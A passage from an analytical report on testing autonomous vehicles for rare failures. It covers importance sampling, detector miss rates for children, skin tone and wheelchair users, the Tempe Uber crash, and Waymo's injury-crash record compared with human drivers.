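The rise from 34.0% to 98.5% depends heavily on the definition of a critical failure. A frame counts only if the detector missed somebody in it and the frame belongs to one of the listed conditions. Of the 1,000 frames, 634 had a risk score of zero and so could never count. Even if the detector had missed someone in every frame, a random selection would be expected to reach only about 37%. It reached 34.0%, so roughly 93% of the frames that could count did. Choosing 200 frames at random from the 366 that could count would probably have scored about 93% too, without any ranking by weight.

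Hüger describes the figures, including the 98.5%, as a measure of how productive the search was. The 98.5% isn't a failure rate for ordinary driving, because he chose frames that looked difficult. The detector missed a smaller share of pedestrians in the RISC frames than in the random ones. Overall, it missed about nine pedestrians in ten, so failures were easy to find. The experiment doesn't show how well RISC would find the failures of a detector that misses one person in 500.

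The 1,000 frames included only two tagged as night and three as glare, so RISC could select few of either, although night had the second-highest weight. It selected both night frames and none of the glare frames.

Another weakness is that the software used the detector's own output to tag small pedestrians, crowds and people near vehicles. If the detector finds nobody in a frame, the frame can't get any of those tags. RISC is therefore least likely to flag a person the detector misses completely, unless the frame is tagged because of someone else in it or its image quality.

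### Importance sampling

A tester can make dangerous events more common in a test and still estimate how often the car would crash on real roads. The method, called importance sampling, gives each crash a weight that corrects for how much more often the test produced that kind of situation:

crash rate ≈ (1/n) × Σᵢ cᵢ × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here n is the number of simulated trips, and cᵢ is 1 if trip i ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't. A trip like trip i has probability p(xᵢ) on real roads and q(xᵢ) in the test.

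Suppose one real trip in 10,000 includes a dangerous cut-in, in which another driver swerves in front of the car. The car crashes in a tenth of those trips and never in any others, so its true crash rate is one in 100,000 trips. A tester simulates 1,000 trips and puts a cut-in into half of them, which produces about 50 crashes. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is

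50 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.00001

or one in 100,000, which is correct. Without importance sampling, the tester would need about five million trips to see 50 crashes.

Now suppose the car also crashes in one of every 100,000 ordinary trips, for a reason nobody has thought of. The true crash rate is now about two in 100,000. The test includes only 500 ordinary trips, so there is a 99.5% chance that none of them ends in such a crash and the tester reports half the true rate. If one does, its weight is about 2, and the estimate jumps to one crash in 500 trips, which is 100 times too high. The estimates would average out to the true rate over many repetitions of the test, but in this example almost any single estimate is far from it.

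According to *Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity* (2024), importance sampling may not converge to an accurate estimate when the number of tests is strictly limited. Liu and Feng add that its variance can grow exponentially with the number of variables, which is why most early uses involved simple scenes with few vehicles. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) tested a complete driving system, including its learned perception, on a simulated highway. They reduced the number of simulations needed by a factor of only 2 to 20 compared with random sampling.

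### Traffic that learns when to be dangerous

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues achieved a much larger speed-up by training the simulated traffic. Most of the other vehicles drive normally most of the time, but at selected moments a neural network sets the probability that one of them makes a dangerous move, such as cutting in. The probability of the same move in normal traffic is known, so the software can calculate how much weight to give any crash that follows.

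Rare events also made the network hard to train, since most moments in traffic provide no information about crashes. Feng and colleagues therefore removed the uneventful moments from its training data and joined the critical ones together. In one experiment, they removed 99.3% of time steps. The network learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all the data did not improve.

In the main test, a simulated car drove 400 metres along a two-lane highway. It crashed about once in 6.3 million runs in normal traffic and about once in 310 in the trained traffic. Measuring the crash rate to within 30% took 190 million runs in normal traffic but 91,000 in the trained traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. Feng and colleagues also completed 234 million runs in normal traffic, and the two methods gave consistent crash rates, crash types and crash severity.

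They then drove a real car running Autoware, an open-source driving system, on two test tracks among virtual vehicles. They needed 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other, instead of an estimated 25 million and 21 million.

The agreement between the fast and slow versions is good evidence that the weighting works. But both versions used the same simulator, so their agreement isn't evidence that the simulated traffic behaves like real traffic. The study also covered only other vehicles and the layout of the road, so a car that failed in heavy rain would have had the same crash rate as one that didn't.

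### An independent driving test

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (October 2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues proposed that independent testers use these methods to examine cars before large-scale deployment. The testers would give each car two tests, one on specific skills and one in general traffic, without needing access to the software.

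The group tried both on a newer version of Autoware and published the results in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026). The skills test covered 14 situations, such as merging into a roundabout, with 33 to 99 cases of each. To pass a situation, Autoware had to complete every case three times without a collision. It passed six of the 14. It never hit a pedestrian at a marked crossing, but it hit 79% of those who crossed elsewhere.

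In the general test, Autoware drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated town among vehicles that sometimes made dangerous moves. After weighting, it crashed about once every 330 miles, about 1,000 times as often as human drivers. Autoware is research software, and Liu and colleagues note that it may not match commercial systems, so this result is weak evidence about robotaxis. But it shows that an independent test can identify a very unsafe system without putting anyone at risk. Telling whether a car is slightly safer or slightly more dangerous than human drivers would require a much more accurate simulator.

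The general test also revealed faults that nobody had been looking for. In one, Autoware changed its path to avoid a vehicle entering a small roundabout and then got stuck, but only when the two vehicles were in a particular position relative to each other. The developers fixed the fault after Liu and colleagues reported it.

That fault raises a doubt about the skills test. Its designers attach 95% confidence to a pass by assuming that a car that handles one case will probably handle similar ones, and they count a narrower range of cases as similar when the cases are harder. Littlewood and Strigini had warned that assumptions of this kind don't hold for software, because a tiny change in the input can cause a failure. A car could pass every roundabout case in the test and still get stuck if another vehicle were half a metre further forward.

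The group also tested a Tesla running Full Self-Driving software on a real track. It passed all ten cases, including five in which a child-sized dummy crossed its path. By the same calculation as the rule of three, ten passes exclude only failure rates above 26%.

### What the simulator has to get right

A crash rate from a simulator is only as accurate as the event frequencies used to calculate it. In the cut-in example, the weight depends on the estimate of one cut-in per 10,000 trips. If the developer based that estimate on three cut-ins in 30,000 recorded trips, the true frequency could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth of the estimate to almost three times as high. The crash rate has the same uncertainty, and simulating a million more trips won't reduce it.

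The simulated people and vehicles also have to behave realistically. Liu and colleagues compared their simulated human drivers with five years of crash data from Michigan. The simulated drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, and the real ones 3.00 times. This match is limited evidence of realism, because the method adjusts how often simulated drivers make mistakes until their crashes resemble real ones. It also doesn't show how real drivers would react to an automated car that brakes unexpectedly.

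For rare groups, the biggest gap in testing is perception. Liu and colleagues bypassed Autoware's perception software and gave the system the true position of every object, so a car that could never detect a wheelchair would have got the same result. Liu and colleagues suggest adding realistic simulated sensor data in future.

*Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) uses a statistical model of the mistakes that a perception system makes on real sensor data, and introduces similar mistakes into the simulation. In tests of automatic braking, this method efficiently estimated the probability of rare failures. But building the model requires examples of the perception system's mistakes. If the real data include a dozen wheelchair users and the system detected them all, there is too little data to tell whether it misses one in 100 or one in 100,000.

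When the rare case is a wheelchair user, a developer can reduce these problems by counting how often its cars encounter one and by checking the simulated detector against the real one on a track. But if nobody has thought of a situation, its frequency is unknown and the simulator includes it only by chance.

Random driving, by contrast, includes unknown situations at their natural frequency. Dividing the number of kinds of surprise seen exactly once by the distance driven therefore gives an estimate of how often new kinds will appear. The statistician I. J. Good developed this rule from work by Alan Turing. In Koopman's heavy-tail example, a billion test miles would reveal about 990 kinds of surprise exactly once, so the car should meet a new kind about once every 1.01 million miles. This matches the figure in the example, although the rule doesn't require knowing how many kinds exist.

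Roughly estimating how often a developer's cars meet something new takes far fewer than a billion miles. Ten million miles would produce about ten surprises, nearly all of them new, which would put the true rate between about one per 540,000 miles and one per 2.1 million. A fleet of 200 cars with safety drivers could cover that distance in about a year. However, the developer would have only about ten examples of how its cars respond.

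## Do perception systems miss some groups more often, and do misses become crashes?

Robotaxi companies have published little about how often their software misses particular groups of people, so most public evidence comes from researchers who run freely available detectors on street photographs. Their studies consistently find that detectors miss children more often than adults. The evidence of a difference by skin tone is much weaker than early reports suggested, and there is hardly any evidence on wheelchair users.

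### Children

*Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandão, 2019) compared 33 detection methods on the same photographs of 589 people. The 24 best methods all missed children more often than adults. On average, their miss rate for children was 7 percentage points higher, or 1.4 times the rate for adults. The differences between women and men were small and not statistically significant.

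The agreement among the 24 methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because they were all tested on the same children, who numbered only about 41, or 7% of the people. If several of those children happened to be crouching, all 24 methods could have done worse on children for that reason alone. The photographs also show ordinary urban scenes rather than the view from a car.

In a larger study, *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023) ran eight detectors on 8,311 images from four driving datasets. They labelled 591 children and 19,524 adults, leaving out anyone who was largely hidden or less than 50 pixels tall. In the paper's revised version, the detectors missed an average of 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults.

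That 20-point gap varies between detectors. The figures below come from a check in which Li and colleagues used all the children and a random 80% of the adults.

| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 26.1% | 5.0 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.1% | 26.6% | 5.2 |
| YOLOX | 12.7% | 42.5% | 3.3 |
| PRNet | 44.4% | 61.3% | 1.4 |

The detectors a developer would prefer have the most unequal results. But PRNet, with the smallest ratio, misses more than twice as many children as Faster R-CNN, so choosing it for equality would make children less safe. Brandão found the same pattern in 2019, when the best method missed children almost twice as often as adults but still found more children than the runner-up.

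### Skin tone and a corrected figure

Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, tested eight detectors on American driving images in which they had labelled people's skin tone. They scored the detectors by average precision, which is out of 100 and rises when a detector finds more people and falls when it raises false alarms. The score also depends on how closely the detector's box has to match the one a human drew.

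| Required overlap between boxes | Lighter-skinned people | Darker-skinned people | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.0 | 91.4 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 67.1 | 55.9 | 11.2 |

At the 75% threshold, a loosely fitting box counts as a failure even though the software has detected the person. The study is therefore evidence that detectors drew less accurate boxes around darker-skinned people, not that they failed to detect them. An inaccurate box can still matter because the car may use it to estimate where someone is and where they are going.

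The test included only 100 darker-skinned people. Wilson and colleagues calculated that this group's score could be off by as much as 17 points, and that confirming a gap of 5 points would take about 4,000 darker-skinned people and 12,000 lighter-skinned ones. They also found the gap in their larger set of training images, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

Four years later, the first version of Li and colleagues' paper reported that detectors missed 38.6% of dark-skinned people and 31.1% of light-skinned people, a gap of 7.5 points. In the revised version, retitled *Bias Behind the Wheel*, the detectors miss light-skinned people slightly more often, by 0.44 points. The gap for children hardly changed, from 19.7 points to 20.1.

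The 7.5-point gap in the original results came almost entirely from two detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, which had gaps of 31 and 28 points. The other six averaged about 0.2. YOLOX and RetinaNet also missed exactly the same share of dark-skinned people, 38.78%, which is an odd coincidence for two different programs and may point to a data-processing error. In the revised results for dry weather, each misses less than 4% of dark-skinned people.

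The older figure still circulates, for example in Government Technology's *Are driverless cars less effective at spotting kids and people of color?* The correction doesn't prove that detectors work equally well for all skin tones, since Li and colleagues' sample included only 789 dark-skinned people, all from one dataset. But a regulator with limited testing time has much better evidence for starting with children than with skin tone.

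### Why detectors miss people

The remedy depends on why detectors miss children. If the training data contain too few children, developers can collect more images, but that won't change how small a distant child appears in the picture.

Examples of a small group also have little influence on training, because common examples outnumber them. Wilson and colleagues corrected for this by tripling the weight of mistakes on darker-skinned people. The strict score for this group rose from 53.5 to 58.3, but the score for lighter-skinned people also rose, from 59.8 to 63.4, so most of the gap remained.

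Li and colleagues tested the effect of imbalance by reducing the number of adults to a fifth, and the gap for children persisted. But they changed only the test images, after the detectors had finished training, so the check can't show whether more children in the training data would have helped.

Small size in the image probably explains part of the gap. Children take up fewer pixels than adults at the same distance, and Li and colleagues found that the people detectors missed tended to have small bounding boxes.

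Posture and occlusion (something blocking the view) affect detection even when people appear large in the image. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians in 31 European cities, using labels for the position and visibility of 17 points on each body. The average miss rate was 22.5%. The table shows how much the miss rate rose in different circumstances.

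| Circumstance | Rise in miss rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| An ankle, knee or hip is hidden | 21.1 |
| A wrist, elbow or shoulder is hidden | 12.2 |
| An eye, an ear or the nose is hidden | 4.7 |
| Legs are straight and together, not bent or apart | 6.8 |
| The person is side-on, not facing away | 6.3 |
| The person is side-on, not facing the car | 3.0 |

When Khoshkdahan and colleagues repeated the analysis using only people more than 110 pixels tall, the differences for posture changed by less than 1.5 points, so small image size doesn't explain them. The result for side views is worrying because people crossing in front of a car are usually side-on to it. Occlusion may add to the danger for children, since a parked car that hides an adult's legs can hide most of a child. Li and colleagues excluded people who were largely hidden, so their gap of 20 points leaves out much of this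 effect.

Miss rates also depend on the confidence threshold that developers choose. A detector gives each possible person a confidence score, and the software ignores any that score below the threshold. One general-purpose detector in the 2025 study, YOLOv12-S, missed 6% of pedestrians with no threshold and 62% with a threshold of 0.75. With a lower threshold, the car misses fewer people but brakes more often for things that aren't there.

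Darkness and bad weather make everyone harder to detect. In Li and colleagues' revised results, rain raised the average miss rate from 18% to 29% for adults and from 39% to 51% for children, so the gap between them stayed at about 21 points. Every detector's miss rate for children in rain was a multiple of 5%, which suggests that the rainy images contain only about 20 children. The gap between children and adults was larger at night than by day. Wilson and colleagues found no sign that darkness explained the gap between skin tones, but their night images included only 15 darker-skinned people.

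### Wheelchair users

No one appears to have published a miss rate for wheelchair users measured from a moving car. Li and colleagues left out disability because annotators can't identify it consistently in images from car cameras. *Comparison Of Deep Object Detectors On A New Vulnerable Pedestrian Dataset* (2022) includes disabled pedestrians but puts them all in one class.

The closest evidence comes from *PMMA*, for which Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) filmed people with wheelchairs, walkers and canes in a Montreal car park. They labelled more than 28,000 images and trained seven detectors on them. The highest average precision was 73.9 when a detection had to overlap the label by at least 50%, and 49.5 when averaged over that threshold and stricter ones.

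These scores reflect category errors as well as missed people, so they aren't miss rates. The dataset has nine categories, including separate ones for a person pushing a wheelchair, the person sitting in it, and the two together. A detector that finds both people but confuses the categories loses points.

The test was also easier than a street in some ways. Graduate students played the wheelchair users, using three wheelchairs on a single day, so the detectors were trained and tested on the same place and equipment. The camera stood on a four-metre pole, where parked cars block less of the view than they do for a camera on a car.

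Khoshkdahan and colleagues' finding about hidden legs suggests that perception systems might miss wheelchair users more often, because a wheelchair changes how the lower half of the body looks. But they didn't label wheelchair users, so this is only a hypothesis.

### From one image to a whole encounter

Brandão's statement that missing a pedestrian "will most likely lead to a collision" is true only if the person is in the car's path and the software keeps missing them. Each of these studies scored images one at a time, but a car gets many images of a person as it approaches.

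The chance that a detector misses a pedestrian for a whole encounter depends heavily on whether its misses are independent from image to image. Suppose a detector misses people in 5% of images and, as in the earlier example, has ten images of each pedestrian. The chance of missing a pedestrian in all ten is about 10⁻¹³ if the misses are independent, but it is still 5% if one cause hides the same people in every image.

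Real detectors probably fall somewhere in between. If something hides 1% of people in every image and the detector randomly misses the rest in about 4% of images, the average miss rate per image is still 5%. But the miss rate over a ten-image encounter is 1%, because the detector almost never randomly misses the same person in all ten images. All three detectors would get the same score on a test that uses single images.

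Capturing several images doesn't necessarily make detection more equal across groups, either. The next table uses Faster R-CNN's results from the check above and assumes that the car captures five images before it is too late to brake.

| | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Missed in one image | 5.2% | 26.1% |
| Missed in all five, if misses are independent | 1 in 2.6 million | 1 in 830 |
| Missed in all five, if the same people are always missed | 5.2% | 26.1% |

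If misses are independent, both groups are much safer than the single-image results suggest, but the detector misses children about 3,000 times as often as adults instead of five times. The miss rate for adults would be well below the limit of one in 200,000 encounters derived earlier from the EU's figure, while the rate for children would be about 240 times that limit.

### Do deployed cars have the same problem?

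Jie Zhang, one of Li's co-authors, told reporters that carmakers don't reveal their pedestrian detection software but usually build it on the same open-source systems, so "we can be quite sure" that it has the same bias. Government Technology also quotes Waymo's reply that its cars use lidar and radar as well as cameras.

Neither argument settles the question. A company can start with an open-source network and train it on far more images of children than any academic has. Faster R-CNN dates from 2015. Deployed systems also track people over time, so missing someone in one image may not matter. Waymo's reply is a good reason not to apply the 20-point gap to its cars, but it doesn't give a miss rate for children.

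Extra sensors improve pedestrian detection on average. In *DeepFusion* (2022), a lidar detector had an average precision of 77.1 for pedestrians in nuScenes. Adding a camera raised the score by 6.6 points, and adding both a camera and radar raised it by 7.5. But nearly all the pedestrians in nuScenes are adults, so the improvement could be much smaller for children without noticeably changing the overall score.

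Ma, Peri and colleagues (2023) evaluated rare classes separately in *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion*. A small child reflects few laser pulses, and one established lidar detector scored only 0.1 out of 100 on children. In an updated version of the paper, a 2026 detector that combines lidar and cameras still scores only 9.2 on rare classes, compared with 79.8 on common ones.

These scores are alarming, but they count a detection only if both the label and the position are right. A detector that labels a child as an adult gets no credit in the child score, although a car would probably still brake. Ma and colleagues agree that this mistake is much less serious than not detecting the child, and they propose a second score that gives partial credit when a detector confuses similar classes.

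As they define it, however, the new score stops penalising a detector for labelling an adult as a child, but a child labelled only as an adult still counts as missed. So neither score shows how many children the software did not detect at all, which is the figure a regulator needs.

### The crash in Tempe

A car can also detect someone in time and still hit them. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crossing. The NTSB reconstructed what the software did.

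| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | With lidar data, the class changed repeatedly between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle" |
| 1.5 | The software classified her as "other", partly in the car's path, and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It classified her as a bicycle fully in the car's path, and a one-second delay began |
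| 0.2 | The delay ended, and the car sounded an alert and began to slow down |
| 0 | The car hit her at about 39 mph |

The perception error was that the software classified the pedestrian in several ways, "with varying expectations of future travel path", according to an official description quoted by Volk and colleagues. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't use them to work out that she was crossing. It predicted either that she would stay still or that she would travel along the next lane. Its designers also hadn't allowed for pedestrians crossing the road away from a crosswalk, so a correct classification might not have been enough.

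Because of the prediction error, the car failed to brake. At 44 mph, firm braking (6 m/s²) stops a car in about 32 metres, so braking had to start at least 1.6 seconds before impact to avoid the crash. The radar had detected Herzberg four seconds before that deadline. By the time the software recognised the danger, the car could no longer stop in time, but braking firmly at once would have cut the impact speed to roughly 22 mph. Uber had added the one-second delay to keep false alarms from causing sudden braking.

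The car's safety driver was looking at a phone and took the steering wheel only an instant before impact. Uber had also set the Volvo's own emergency braking to be off whenever Uber's software was driving. The NTSB gave the driver's inattention as the probable cause and criticised Uber's weak safety procedures.

This was an experimental system from 2018, so the crash isn't evidence that current robotaxis would make the same mistakes. But the software would have passed a test that required only detecting Herzberg at some point.

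### Counting a miss by its consequences

An ordinary miss rate counts all misses equally. Suppose one detector misses ten of 1,000 pedestrians, all on distant pavements, and another misses only one, who is directly in front of the car. The second detector has the lower miss rate, but only its miss is likely to lead to an injury. Safety-weighted metrics are meant to correct for this.

One approach is to ask whether the detection comes early enough. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a study from the American standards institute NIST, calculate the distance in metres that a car needs for a comfortable stop:

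d = s × r / 3.6 + s² / (250 × f)

Here s is the speed in km/h, r is the reaction time in seconds, and f is the grip of the road. At 30 mph with a one-second reaction time, the stopping distance d is about 26 metres on dry asphalt (f = 0.75) and 51 metres on wet asphalt (f = 0.25). A car that first detects an object at 40 metres can therefore stop in time on the dry road but not on the wet one. Vassilev and colleagues tested detection of stop signs, not people, and found that fog and low sun impaired it most.

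Volk and colleagues' metric, which scores a miss by the collision it could cause, would also score the two detectors differently. The first detector's ten distant misses would not lower the collision part of its score, while the second detector's miss could reduce its score for that image to zero. A miss that risked a serious injury would halve the score, and one that risked a minor injury would cut it by a quarter. The metric also requires more accurate boxes for nearby objects and treats late detection as a failing.

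But the collision penalty applies only to objects that the software hasn't detected. In Tempe, it would not have applied once the software had detected Herzberg, although losing her track would have lowered a different part of the score. The nuScenes measure that compares driving plans is better suited to such errors, as long as the planning software responds properly to a correct description of the scene.

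A score weighted by consequence shows whether one group is in more danger only if the developer reports it by group. RISC, the method for choosing test images, weights conditions partly by harm, but a developer could go further and calculate expected injuries separately for children and adults. If the software misses children five times as often as adults, and missed children are twice as likely as missed adults to be running into the road, the vehicle would hit children about ten times as often per encounter.

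## What the driving record shows about rare situations

Crash records can show how often a robotaxi actually hits a child or a cyclist, which tests on photographs can't. American robotaxis have now driven far enough for researchers to compare their injury crashes with those of human drivers. Nearly all the usable mileage comes from one company, Waymo.

### Fewer injury crashes overall

According to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had 3.77, so its cars had 82% fewer.

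| Crashes with… | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| a serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| an airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| an injury, involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| an injury, involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| an injury, involving a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

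The counts include injuries to anyone in the crash, regardless of who was at fault. The intervals are calculated from Waymo's counts and account only for chance, not for errors in the estimate for human drivers.

That estimate comes from police crash records and traffic data in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo weights it towards the areas where its cars drive most. Waymo also raises the human injury rate, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction would be 74%. The human estimate would have to be more than five times the true rate for the difference to disappear.

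The human crash rate also depends on whether one counts crashes or crashed vehicles. In 2022, Americans had about 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo uses crashed vehicles for the human rate, which is the fair comparison because when a Waymo car and a human-driven car collide, each fleet has one crashed vehicle.

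In an earlier, peer-reviewed version of the analysis, Waymo researchers Kusano and colleagues (2025) covered 56.7 million miles and found 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, and 82% fewer for both cyclists and motorcyclists. They also found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries, with an interval of 39% to 99%. Later data have narrowed that interval considerably.

Insurance claims are a different kind of evidence because people usually claim against the party they hold responsible. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), from Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, counted nine claims for property damage and two for bodily injury over 25.3 million driverless miles. Human drivers would have had about 78 and 26 over the same distance, so the reductions were 88% and 92%. With only two injury claims, the true reduction for injuries could be from about 72% to 99%. Compared with human-driven cars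 from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were still 86% and 90%. Newer safety equipment therefore explains little of the gap, which partly answers Koopman and Widen's concern about a risk subsidy.

*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the insurers' road safety institute, IIHS, describes the most independent analysis. Researchers read federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers. Their injury crash rate was 81% lower, which is close to Waymo's own figure.

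The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin Waymo's cars crashed 4% more often than human drivers did. The Austin figure covers only about 555,000 miles, according to Collision Repair Mag. Human drivers would have had about two crashes in that distance at the study's overall rate, so the Austin result is mostly due to chance.

IIHS still had to rely on Waymo for the mileage and crash reports, and it couldn't adjust for empty cars, which have nobody inside to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a seat-belt field to identify empty cars and found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty automated car. Among the more serious crashes, 14% of those with an empty automated car injured someone, compared with 44% of those with passengers and 66% of crashes involving human drivers. Empty cars accounted for about 42% of the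 apparent difference in severity between automated and human driving.

Waymo has a strong reply to the claim that empty cars explain the whole result. It says that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes also fell by 82%. On the city streets where it operates, Waymo's fleet very probably causes fewer injuries than the human driving it replaces.

### Deaths

Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths because its cars haven't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. RAND's *Driving to Safety* gives a national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for human drivers, or about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. Over that distance, an equally dangerous fleet would have about a 5% chance of causing no deaths, and a fleet half as dangerous would have a 23% chance. Even a record of no deaths would therefore only weakly distinguish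 the two fleets. The national rate is also a poor match for city streets because it includes rural roads and freeways.

The combined count of serious injuries and deaths is better evidence, since three crashes against 58 is a large difference. It suggests that severe crashes in general have become less common. It is much weaker evidence about a situation that arises once in 500 million miles and usually kills someone, because the fleet has probably not encountered one yet.

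The most serious crashes can also have causes that no perception test would find. The newsletter Understanding AI reviewed 45 serious Waymo crashes in 2025. The crash it considered most clearly Waymo's fault happened because a wheel came off.

### Where the remaining crashes happen

Waymo argues that its cars must be able to handle many of the challenging situations that people face, because otherwise their crash rates would not be so much lower than those of human drivers. This is convincing for situations that come up often, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car, but not for situations too rare to affect the overall crash rate.

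Automated vehicles have a different mix of injury crashes from human drivers. They had 15 crashes between vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers, and 88 front-to-rear crashes, in which one vehicle runs into the back of another, compared with an expected 169. Front-to-rear crashes therefore made up nearly half of their injury crashes, up from about a sixth for human drivers. Risk is more concentrated in these crashes but has not been transferred to them, because they are also less frequent than with human drivers.

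In most front-to-rear crashes, another vehicle seems to have hit the automated car. Jang compared the mix of crashes in federal reports from all operators with the mix in police-reported human crashes between 2021 and 2024. In the more serious front-to-rear crashes, the automated car was hit from behind about eight times as often as it hit the vehicle ahead. Automated cars could still be causing such crashes by braking abruptly for no reason, but Jang found no sign of this in how the cars were moving at impact.

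Some apparent concentrations come from how companies record crashes. In Jang's data, reversing crashes looked ten times as common among serious automated-car crashes as among serious human-driven ones. This was because Jang first counted any crash after which a vehicle needed towing as serious, and companies often tow an automated car that can't resume driving by itself, even if it has little damage. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no serious reversing crashes remained.

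The record shows no risk transfer to pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists as broad groups, since all three had far fewer injury crashes than expected. Waymo doesn't publish separate figures for subgroups of pedestrians, but we can infer something about the larger ones from the small total. Suppose children would account for 15% of the 93 pedestrian crashes expected with human drivers, or about 14. Even if all seven of Waymo's pedestrian crashes had injured children, that would be half the number expected.

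The same reasoning fails for a very small group. If wheelchair users would account for 0.5% of the 93 crashes, human drivers would injure about one every 580 million miles on average. A system ten times as dangerous to them would have injured about five by June 2026, which is consistent with a total of seven crashes. The published percentages can't rule this out, but anyone with full reports on the seven crashes could check it quickly.

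### Dawn, dusk and turning

The best-known evidence that automated cars do badly in particular conditions comes from *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024). The study compared 2,100 accidents involving vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance to 35,113 involving ordinary vehicles, matching accidents that happened in similar circumstances. Accidents with automated cars were less likely in most scenarios, but 5.25 times as likely at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times as likely when turning.

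This kind of case-control study records only accidents, not mileage, so it shows how the mix of accidents differs but can't by itself show how often a car crashes per mile at dusk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human drivers cover 5% of their miles at dawn and dusk and automated cars cover 20%. Even if both had the same crash risk per mile in all conditions, the odds that an accident happened at dawn or dusk would be (0.20/0.80) / (0.05/0.95) = 4.75 times as high for the automated cars. Matching can reduce this problem only if it accounts for the differences in when and where the cars drive.

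Even if the fivefold difference is real, automated cars may be about as safe as human drivers at dusk. If an automated car crashed 80% less often than human drivers in daylight, and its crash rate relative to theirs was 5.25 times higher at dusk, it would lose its advantage at dusk but crash only about 5% more often than they do.

Companies also have to report contacts that are much more minor than those the police record for human drivers. The sample predates most of Waymo's mileage and mixes driverless cars with cars that have a person in charge.

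Later data on turning suggest the opposite. Jang found that the share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path was less than half as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers. The language model that sorted the crashes into types matched the official form only 74% of the time, but it would have had to miss more than half of these turning crashes to explain the gap. Waymo's 96% reduction in intersection injuries fits the same pattern. Jang cautions that the study isn't directly comparable with Abdel-Aty and Ding's, partly because their category covers other kinds of turn.

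The question about dawn and dusk is still open. Waymo can't adjust its comparison for time of day because the public mileage data for human drivers are annual averages. The hypothesis is plausible because poor light impairs pedestrian detectors. Waymo could test part of it by publishing its own crash rates for each hour of the day.

### What other companies publish

No comparable rate exists for other American operators. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not the miles they drive, and Waymo is the only one that volunteers its driverless mileage, according to IIHS. Of the 159 police-reportable crashes that IIHS found with automation engaged, 50 involved Cruise, 10 Zoox and 10 other companies, but without mileage these counts don't show how safe those companies' vehicles are.

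*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) gives a rough industry-wide estimate of 9.4 incidents per million miles in 2024 and 5.4 in 2025. Its 2025 mileage comes from scaling up Waymo's announced totals using a guess at Waymo's market share. The incidents include minor property damage, and NHTSA narrowed the reporting rules for such damage during 2025, so part of the drop may come from the rule change.

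Early figures from San Francisco were based on little driving. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that automated cars with a safety driver crashed about as often as human drivers did. Its data on cars without a safety driver covered about a million miles from Waymo and 750,000 from Cruise. At Waymo's present rate, a fleet would have one injury crash about every 1.5 million miles.

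Crash reports are hard to compare between companies. When nobody is in the car, Waymo enters "none" for the type of driver, while Cruise entered a remote operator. A search for "none" in reports from 2021 to 2024 returns 455 crashes from Waymo and one from all other companies combined.

### Cruise and the pedestrian under the car

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but still hit her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching roughly 7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

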